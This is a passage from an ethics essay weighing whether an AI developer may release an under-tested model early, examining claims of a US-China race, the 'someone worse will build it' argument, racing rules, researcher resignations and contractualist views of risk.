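But the argument doesn't support an early release. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), an Anthropic co-founder told a congressional committee that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" and that developers also had to get safety right. Amodei has written that the real risk to American leadership is selling chips to China, not a state safety law for the largest companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to compete fiercely, valued a lead partly because the leader could use some of it to work on safety. A lead provides that benefit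 only if the country uses it that way. Alder's extra two months of testing would use up at most a sixth of a 12-month American lead, and would leave at least four months of a six-month lead.

Critics also dispute the argument itself. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China will not go to war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and that afterward either China will accept American terms or the United States can overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Ding objects that Anthropic presents only two futures, and that worldwide repression does not readily follow from China keeping pace in AI. People in Brazil or Nigeria can't vote in American elections, and might reasonably prefer that neither country dominate them.

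Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's own interests from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim holds only if one side's victory would be much better for the world. Someone who relies on the moral claim can't ignore the rest of the world when deciding how much risk to take.

### Whether China is racing

The case for hurrying is much stronger if China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, examined the evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and "in significant regards" remained one. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly between American companies.

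In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. The government was mainly trying to spread AI through the economy, and he and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Even China's 2017 plan, which first alarmed many Americans, had modest targets. According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, it aimed for an AI industry worth about $190 billion by 2030, less than one forecast of the American market's size that year.

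The picture hadn't changed much by May 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI+, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan China released in March mentions it, but promises only to "explore development paths". The government had made no concerted attempt to centralize computing power, as a serious state project would need to. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues, who cite events as late as September, still conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

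These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote the 2025 study, the Wire China article and the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him too. Most of the evidence is also public, and public documents such as five-year plans wouldn't mention a secret program.

Anthropic interprets China's conduct differently. It points to tens of billions of dollars in state spending on AI and chips, laboratories that evade export controls, and large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). It also reports that executives at Chinese laboratories call the shortage of computing power a main constraint. China may therefore be holding back partly because it lacks chips, and its aims could change if it got them. But a country can want powerful AI, and even copy it, without committing all its resources to superintelligence.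 There is strong evidence that China is engaged in ordinary competition, but only weak evidence of a state-led rush to build superintelligence.

Americans have misjudged a race before. In the late 1950s many politicians, including John F. Kennedy, believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting. In June 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25, and it was clear that the United States was ahead. Analysts can also underestimate a rival, and the first Soviet atomic bomb came earlier than most American analysts expected. But people who sell weapons, or campaign on the need for them, gain when the enemy looks strong.

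AI companies can gain in the same way. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was just "a sales pitch". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress. It proposes that intelligence staff track data centers' electricity use and chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organizations and researchers. Alder can't do most of that, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

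### How race talk can start a race

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about talk of an AI race in their paper *An AI race for strategic advantage*, a year after China published its plan. They accepted that such talk reflected some real changes, such as national ambitions to lead, but worried that both a race and the mere belief in one could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely.

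Public statements about a race can create a security dilemma, as weapons can. If American officials announce that they are racing China, a Chinese official who wants more money for AI can quote them, and a colleague who wants stricter safety rules looks naive. Transformer gives an example from the summer of 2025, when the White House published an AI plan whose first line declared that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

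Race talk also changes policy at home. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) is a book of essays against this way of speaking. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors think race talk is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

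People can still speak up about a danger they have good evidence for. But if Alder tells Congress that China is racing, and Beijing then speeds up because Congress believed the claim, Alder has helped create its own excuse for competing. Alder should be at least as careful with such a claim as with a claim about its own model.

### Talks and threats in 2026

The two governments did begin to talk. In May, as Transformer notes, the Wall Street Journal reported that they were weighing official discussions about AI. Ferguson thought that China had unusually good reasons to agree to limits, because it was behind. The Soviet Union, by contrast, wasn't ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up.

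In September, President Trump refused Amodei's call for a slower pace, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Alberto also quotes China's Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Yet on 25 September, after Xi visited the United States, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in November but still asked the government to keep its export controls. Washington can learn of an accident through the channel, but not whether Birch finished its tests. Still, the channel's existence makes it harder to claim that asking Beijing for anything more would be useless.

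*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a harsher way to prevent a race. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, perhaps by attacking its data centers. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any state from trying. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and the United States and China could hardly bomb each other's data centers without risking nuclear war. Even a threat that worked would be morally troubling. A data center may also run software for hospitals and banks, and its neighbors would live under threat because of a project they didn't choose. A government serious about the threat would also have to be ready to act on poor evidence, so a mistaken belief that a rival was ahead, like the missile gap of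 the Cold War, could lead to an attack. The threat might still be less dangerous than an unlimited race, but it would be a poor substitute for inspections that both sides had agreed to.

### Whether this is a supreme emergency

Even people who think states must respect the rights of foreigners and civilians often allow an exception for the worst cases. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the best-known version, which it calls "supreme emergency", a phrase borrowed from Winston Churchill. Walzer argues that a political community may override the rights of innocent people only if it faces a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

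Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain had no other great power fighting beside it and few ways to hurt Germany, and a Nazi victory would have meant the murder and enslavement of whole peoples. Walzer thinks that deliberately bombing civilians may have been defensible then, though it still violated their rights. He thinks it was no longer defensible once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and the worst danger had passed. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that point.

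Permanent rule by an AI-powered dictatorship would be grave enough to qualify, but losing some exports or having to bargain with a stronger China wouldn't. Many warnings about the race fail to distinguish between these outcomes. An advantage in AI also might not be permanent. A writer for the Lowy Institute thinks Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, much as the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

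Imminence is harder to show. In *2028* Anthropic says there is a "limited period of time" in which to act, but also that the United States has a large lead in chips and that the competition has no finish line. That doesn't sound like Britain's situation in 1940. Ding accuses the company of strategically invoking a state of emergency "for its own purposes". He notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now expects it by 2028. Ding's research on more than ten earlier technologies suggests that they take much longer to affect national power. Electricity, for instance, took decades to change armies. He admits that AI could be different, particularly if it speeds up its own development. A government would be foolish to plan only for the slow case, but preparing for a possible emergency doesn't require the exceptions that an actual one might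 allow.

A defender of early release could reply that Walzer's test is too strict for Alder, which would only be risking harm to civilians, not aiming at it. That is a fair point, and Walzer has a different rule for such cases. Soldiers may attack a military target even if they foresee some civilian deaths, but the harm must be proportionate, and they must try to reduce it even at greater risk to themselves. For Alder, the obvious way to reduce the harm is to finish the tests, and the burden it must accept is the delay. An early release therefore fails this less strict test too, unless the delay itself would put the country in serious danger.

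### Whether a company may claim a state's permission

Even if the danger were that serious, someone would have to decide that it justified putting the public at risk. Walzer gives that decision to political leaders acting for a community. He doesn't think a private person may attack innocent people even to save her own life.

A democratic government has better standing to decide than Alder does. Voters can remove it, courts can review some of its decisions, and its spies and satellites can check claims about China. Alder's directors answer to investors, who would make money from the release. A government can also compare accepting the risk from Alder's model with other ways of protecting the country, such as tightening export controls or repairing vulnerable software, while Alder can offer only its model.

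Companies may still act for their country's safety without waiting for the government. They can guard their models against theft, refuse to sell to a hostile army and warn officials about an attack. But they may not harm bystanders to develop AI faster, even if the technology would help their country in a war.

A government request would strengthen Alder's position but not settle the matter. If officials had examined the evidence and asked for an early release, Alder could reasonably give some weight to their judgement on China. It would still know more than they did about its unfinished tests, and it would have to tell them what those tests might find. A vague wish for America to win AI would not count as such a request. Alder also could not decently claim a state's freedom to take risks while lobbying to avoid the public control that comes with it.

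An early release also does little for the country, even if Birch is Chinese. It doesn't stop Birch from releasing its own model, and it may give Birch a better model to distill two months sooner. If American hospitals and power companies urgently need Alder's model to find flaws in their software, Alder can give a few of them supervised access while it finishes the tests, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. That would serve the national interest better than selling the model to everyone.

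## Testing the claim that someone worse will build it

Birch may be the more careless of the two companies, whatever country it comes from. Alder can then argue that if it holds back, someone worse will build the technology anyway. This defence does not depend on markets or national interest. It is a replaceability argument, because it depends on who would take Alder's place. Arms dealers and weapons scientists used this kind of argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

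Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this developer takes part.
2. If this developer takes part, carefully and at the frontier, the total risk to the world will be lower than if it stays out.
3. An act that lowers the total risk to the world is permissible, and may even be a duty.
4. So this developer may take part, and perhaps must.

People who use the argument rarely state the third step, although most of the philosophical objections concern it. They also tend to be vague about what "taking part" means, which could be founding a company, staying at the frontier for another year, or releasing one half-tested model. The company's existence might be justified even if releasing that model is not.

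### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest case of this kind. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so a company that chose well could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. In his account, Anthropic's own models would be safer, and rivals could copy the safety techniques it published. Rivals would also want to match any practice that attracted talented staff, and detailed public analyses of the risks would help society oversee the whole industry.

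Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible, since a company that loses a good researcher will want to know the reason. thezvi likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name whatever Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may get a false impression of what attracts people.

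Amodei says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But in his November 2026 essay he acknowledges "a real tension" between using a leading position to raise rivals' standards and speeding up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

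thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, which is a poor bargain if the top isn't high enough. He also picks up a concession from one of Amodei's footnotes, that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If so, the benefits of a good example don't by themselves show that Anthropic has to lead.

### When a careful developer lowers the risk

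Some invented figures show how the argument can succeed or fail. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent without the careful developer. If it enters, it has a 40 percent chance of leading, which would lower the risk to 6 percent. Otherwise a rival leads, and the risk rises above 10 percent because the extra competitor has made everyone hurry.

If the risk under a rival rises to 12 percent, the total is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 12, or 9.6 percent, so entry reduces the overall risk slightly. If it rises to 13 percent, the total is 10.2 percent and entry increases the overall risk. The break-even point is about 12.7 percent. A developer can therefore be twice as safe as its rivals and still increase the overall risk by entering.

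The race to the top affects the calculation by changing the estimated risk under a rival. Perhaps the faster race adds 4 percentage points to that risk and the careful developer's good example removes 2, which brings it to 12 percent. If the example removes only 1 point, the risk is 13 percent. Whether this developer should exist then depends on a one-point difference in how much imitation reduces the risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

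The other estimates matter about as much. The table starts from the favourable case and changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the favourable case | Total risk if the developer enters |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Risk under a rival is 13%, not 12% | 10.2% |
| Chance of leading is 30%, not 40% | 10.2% |
| Risk under the careful developer is 8%, not 6% | 10.4% |

Smaller errors can also add up. The total risk is again 10.4 percent if the careful developer has a 35 percent chance of leading, its own risk is 6.5 percent, and the risk under a rival is 12.5 percent.

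Even the starting figure of 10 percent is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the careful developer had stayed out. Its staff would have worked elsewhere, and some of them might have made its rivals more careful. If their influence would have lowered the risk to 9 percent, entry is harmful even in the favourable case.

A developer that compares leading only with not existing may also miss a better option, which is to stay a little behind the frontier. Suppose that from there it has only a 10 percent chance of leading but adds only half a point to the risk if a rival leads. If its good example still takes off one point, the risk under a rival is 9.5 percent and the total risk is 9.15 percent, compared with the 9.6 percent it could expect by fighting for first place. Leading would carry less risk if a company behind the frontier had much less influence, though Amodei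 says only that the strategy works less powerfully from there.

### Why the errors tend to lean one way

An honest but hopeful executive might use the same formula with a 50 percent chance that her company leads, a 5 percent risk if it does, and an 11 percent risk if a rival does. She would get a total risk of 8 percent and conclude that her company was doing the world considerable good. None of those guesses is absurd, and no one could easily prove her wrong.

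Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team, argues that good motives can make compromises on safety easier to justify. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he considers Anthropic's founding premise sincere and its staff altruistic. But people who think their company is more likely than others to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable.

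The same belief can distort a company's view of its rivals. According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the letter, Zarkesh says that when OpenAI published data from its model training, people at Anthropic were more inclined to see a competitive tactic than a sincere attempt to cooperate. If OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic would have to reconsider whether its own acceleration did any good. In the invented figures, if the rivals are one point safer than the careful developer believes, both before and after it enters, its entry does not reduce the risk, which is 9 percent either way.

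Financial incentives push in the same direction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. An employee can own shares and still reason well, but one who concludes that the company should never have entered the race stands to lose a fortune, a career and probably some friends.

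Even without greed or vanity, the developers that enter a field will tend to be the ones that overestimated the good they would do. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose entry would do harm, and five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging that it would help. The chance that at least one enters is 67 percent, and any that enters will sincerely believe it is helping.

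Outsiders have biases too. A campaigner who has spent ten years opposing AI companies will not want to find that one of them has made the world safer. Developers also often know much more than outsiders about their own precautions. These are reasons to have several people without a stake check the estimates, but hardly reasons to accept the company's version.

### Whether refusing makes a difference

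In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the scientist who works on chemical or biological weapons and says that somebody else would do the job if he didn't. Glover thought that people who care about consequences can't just dismiss this defence. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, and refusing would have no other effects, refusing doesn't save anyone. But he also thought these conditions hold less often than people like to believe.

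A developer's refusal to build a system usually has some effect. It can at least cause a delay, and six more months to study how a model fails may be worth having. "It will happen anyway" doesn't specify when, so a developer could be right that powerful AI is coming and still be responsible for its coming before anyone is ready. The prediction is also partly about the developers who make it. If three leading companies each keep going because they expect the other two to, all three will be right, partly because each gave the others a reason to continue.

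Refusing can also influence others. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months at Anthropic. Another engineer could probably have done his work, but his refusal would have been much harder to replace because of the attention it drew. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post about leaving drew more than 125 million views, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. Coxon was not the only cause of that surge, since the heads of the AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown, and the attention may not last or lead to better rules.

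Glover's other example concerns harms that seem too small to count. A hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly left someone without a meal. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, each can say that no villager will notice what he took, but the villagers go just as hungry.

Developers can divide responsibility in much the same way. Each may say that its latest model sped up the race by only a few weeks, so its contribution to the danger is too small to matter. If ten developers each speed up the race by a few weeks, the field may lose a year of safety research, though none of them believes it did anything serious. Glover answers that each person's share of the harm counts, however small, and even a small fraction of a catastrophe that could kill millions is a large harm.

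### George and Jim

Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) presents two hypothetical cases that bear on the moral step in the argument. In one, George, a chemist with young children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal.

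Jim, a traveller, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldiers' captain offers him the guest's privilege of killing one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The villagers understand the offer and beg him to accept.

A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought this answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, but far from obvious in Jim's case, because it ignores who does the killing. If Jim refuses, the soldiers kill the twenty, and he isn't responsible for their choices in the same way as he is for his own. Williams also worried about integrity, by which he meant a person's ability to live by the commitments that matter most to him. A person loses that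 ability if he must drop those commitments whenever someone worse is ready to act in his place, because the worst people around then control how he lives.

If George's refusal really meant that a zealot made the weapons deadlier, the future victims might not care much about George's integrity. Williams's case works better as a warning against treating the colleague's prediction as decisive than as an appeal to integrity. It also applies less to a company than to George, since a company has no inner life to protect, though its employees do.

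Jim also has a much stronger case for acting than a developer does. He knows what will happen either way, has no time to look for a better option, and earns nothing by shooting. The people at risk have asked him to shoot. A developer is guessing at the odds, stands to make billions, and has usually not asked the people it puts at risk.

George's case is closer to AI, but it differs in an important way. There is only one job, so if George takes it, the zealot can't. When Alder enters the AI field, Birch still has its own staff and computers, and both companies may build powerful models. Alder replaces Birch's work only to the extent that it takes customers, chips or engineers that Birch would otherwise have had, and the rest of Alder's work adds to the total amount of AI development.

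This is especially clear for the release, because Birch won't withdraw its own model if Alder puts out a half-tested one in two months. In the earlier example, where each untested model had a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident, Alder's release raised the total chance to 1.99 percent. Even if Alder is right that "someone worse will release it," it still has to show why the world needs Alder's model as well.

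### Whether another's wrong excuses one's own

Most people think that a person may not commit a serious wrong merely because someone else would have committed it. A man who burns down a house is an arsonist even if someone else was about to burn it down and would have taken less care to get everyone out. Some safety researchers apply the same principle to building a technology that could cause human extinction. They would say that a developer may not build it, however careful the developer is and whatever its rivals plan to do.

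Defenders of Anthropic's strategy can fairly reply that the second arsonist sets out to destroy the house, whereas a careful developer is trying to reduce a risk that already exists. A closer comparison is a surgeon who operates on an unconscious crash victim. The operation might kill him, but leaving him alone would probably be worse. If the careful developer's estimates are right, everyone's risk falls from 10 percent to 9.6 percent, so each person has some reason to be glad that the developer entered.

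Emergency surgery shows that a rule against ever adding a new danger would be too strict. But we let surgeons operate in emergencies because they have trained for years, other doctors can check their records, and the patient can't give or refuse consent. We would think much less of a surgeon who operated on people who were awake and saying no, or who owned shares that would rise sharply if the operation went ahead. The comparison supports a developer that has a clear improvement to offer and can show its work to independent experts, but not one that has privately estimated an improvement of 0.4 points.

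### When every developer makes the same argument

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email later became public in their legal dispute. They founded OpenAI in December 2015. Five years later, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk founded xAI, which he had described as a third option beside Google and OpenAI.

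None of this proves that any of them was wrong about the companies they distrusted. But a replaceability argument meant to put safer developers in charge of AI has helped create several competing companies. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible.

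If four developers each justify their speed by claiming to be the most careful, at least three are mistaken, and each should have noticed that the others were making the same claim. Alder's claim could still be true even if Birch's is false. But when every developer feels equally sure, Alder's confidence is poor evidence. Alder needs evidence that Birch couldn't also produce, such as test results that an outsider has checked.

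### Saunders's rules for racing

Some critics would rather give developers rules than trust their calculations. William Saunders proposed eight in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), after three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He was thinking partly of the Manhattan Project, where scientists who feared a German atomic bomb built bombs that the United States dropped on Japan.

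By Saunders's definition, Alice is racing if she does something that would otherwise be bad for other people, and justifies it by saying it helps her beat Bob and that the world is better off if she wins. She is racing even if she believes that her speed has no effect on Bob's. Alder would be racing if it cut its tests short because of Birch's supposed carelessness.

One of the rules forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders says that a benefit 1.1 times the harm isn't enough, but that 10 times perhaps would be. In the favourable example above, the careful developer has a 40 percent chance of lowering the risk by 4 points, an expected benefit of 1.6 points, and a 60 percent chance of raising it by 2 points, an expected harm of 1.2 points. The benefit is only 1.33 times the harm. For it to be 10 times the harm, the developer's entry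 could raise the risk under a rival from 10 percent to no more than about 10.3 percent.

That rule is very demanding and could stop a careful company from doing something that would help. If the estimates came from a large group of independent experts who broadly agreed, a smaller margin might be reasonable. But when the company makes the estimates itself, wishful thinking could easily produce a figure of 1.33. Saunders also wants independent parties to review the case and examine the costs as rigorously as the benefits.

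His rules for the race itself are easier to accept. A racer should write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop, such as a large lead or a change in its rival's character. Joseph Rotblat, for example, joined the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from having the only bomb, and left when it became clear that Germany wouldn't get one. A racer should also keep checking whether the rival is close, because otherwise, as he puts it, you may "race your own shadow". It should weigh how bad the rival's victory would be against the risks of racing, and seriously try the alternatives, starting with negotiation.

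Saunders thinks a company that stops racing could keep its staff working on products and on making its existing models more reliable, instead of building more capable ones. This answers the common objection that a developer must either race or shut down.

The remaining rules concern power. Decisions that put the world at risk should have the backing of as broad and legitimate an authority as possible, and should at minimum involve people without a conflict of interest. Nobody should give power to people or structures that can't be held to account. An employee should notice when she can no longer uphold her principles, and the safest default is then to leave. Saunders left OpenAI. He says he saw almost no serious attempt there to follow the rules on racing, and that the chief executive could overrule the group that advised on whether a model was safe.

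Alder has followed hardly any of these rules so far. It hasn't asked Birch about Birch's tests, doesn't know how careful Birch is, and hasn't said at what point it would stop racing.

### The people who left in 2026

Several others left after Saunders. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell letter, in which he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he explained that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many readers. His letter is good evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic lowers or raises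 the total risk.

Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Coxon's account of Anthropic's reasoning: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called the pursuit of superintelligence a "hubristic gamble" and asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to say this. But he also told Axios, according to Mint, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew.

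Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon said. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. So people on both sides of this dispute can accept the same estimate of the danger, but they disagree about whether a careful person helps more from inside an AI company.

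OpenAI also lost a safety employee, David Robinson, in the autumn. He had helped draft its preparedness framework, the company's policy for severe risks, and had overseen safety reports for 12 launches. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

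Neither the people who resign from an AI company nor those who stay are a fair sample of informed opinion, because people who lose faith in the company's strategy are more likely to leave. The replaceability argument is also right that if every worried researcher resigned, the companies would be left to people who weren't worried. But those who leave can speak more freely, and they can describe how people inside the company reason in private.

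### What evidence would test the argument

According to 杨, Zarkesh grants that Anthropic has published important safety research, encouraged regulation and delayed training its next model. But he complains that it has also sped up the race, pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and perhaps helped Chinese companies that train on its models' outputs. Both lists could be accurate. To test the argument, we would need to know which practices rivals adopted, and which releases they brought forward, because of Anthropic.

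Safety policies are probably the best evidence of imitation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its preparedness framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. The order looks like copying, but the British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so they had another reason to publish them.

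Saunders recalls that an early draft of OpenAI's framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew to be in the most dangerous category. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI then committed not to release such a model. So some of the improvement came from careful people inside OpenAI, whatever Anthropic contributed from outside. Copied practices can also weaken later. Gulf News, citing CTech, says that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026, though OpenAI says other teams have taken over the work.

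A more recent case involves embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. That would be a success if the other companies give their evaluators the same access, but it would still be hard to tell how much was due to Anthropic's example and how much to widespread alarm over that summer's accidents.

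There is also evidence that competition can hasten a release. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel report that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread through OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one of their own within weeks, and the result was ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model that spring and had chosen to use it for research instead of releasing it, but the belief that it was about to compete seems to have helped prompt ChatGPT's release. OpenAI might have launched a few months later without the rumours, and the claim that someone will build it anyway ignores that kind of delay.

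A developer could gather better evidence. Before each release, it could predict when its rivals' next models will come out, then check whether they arrive earlier than it predicted. It could also ask researchers who chose it over a rival which practices mattered to them, and have an outsider collect the answers so that the researchers feel less pressure to flatter their future employer. Rivals' planning documents would be more informative still, though they usually become public only through leaks and lawsuits. When rivals adopt a practice, it should count for more if the practice takes substantial resources, since companies will copy almost any practice that requires only a press release.

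A developer should also say beforehand what result would change its mind. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. That is a serious commitment, but it doesn't cover the possibility that AI can be built safely and Anthropic is still making a catastrophe more likely, by speeding up rivals more than it improves them. To cover that possibility, Anthropic could promise to give up the lead if independent reviewers concluded that this was happening.

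## Risks to people who have no part in the contest

Alder and Birch could treat each other fairly and still wrong somebody else. Suppose they agree that each may release its model after two months with half the tests done, and both keep to the agreement, so neither has a complaint against the other. Then somebody uses one of the models to attack the power grid, and a villager's hospital loses power. She had no part in the agreement, which exposed her to two half-tested models instead of one.

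Alder can't protect her from every risk, since even a fully tested model might have a fault. So we need a way to tell which risks a developer may impose on people like her.

### Three tests and one release

Some invented figures help compare the main proposals. Releasing in two months instead of four is worth $200 to each of Alder's 10 million customers. It also carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people out of 100 million outsiders, so each outsider's chance of dying is one in 10 million. Suppose people would pay $1 to avoid a risk of that size, which values a life at $10 million, roughly as US regulators do.

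The simplest test weighs expected benefits against expected harms. By this test Alder may release, because the ten expected deaths are valued at $100 million and customers gain $2 billion. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls this the dominant approach in risk analysis and explains why it often works. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. The estimate is reliable because chance evens out over thousands of journeys, which it doesn't do for a single disaster.

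Hansson also objects that the sum leaves out who bears the risk. In his example, a factory is leaking gas. A repairman can stop the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying, or the factory can vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbors a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would result in 0.9 expected deaths, and venting would result in 10. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send him, though about nine more expected deaths is a lot to accept for fairness to one man.

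The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, gives serious weight to such objections. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that, under this theory, an act is right only if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. Each person objects on her own behalf, and the theory doesn't add different people's objections together. We should therefore save Ann from a fatal illness even if we could instead spare any number of other people a mild headache.

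Contractualists disagree about how to weigh a chance of harm. In one of their examples, a million children will die of a virus unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but paralyze one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Scanlon originally judged such choices *ex post*, by how people end up. On this view, we should use the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die under the second, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg.

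Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* view, that we should judge a choice by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine offers every child 8 and the second offers an expected 9.99. On this view, we should use the second, and can tell each family that it was the best bet for their own child. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's argument.

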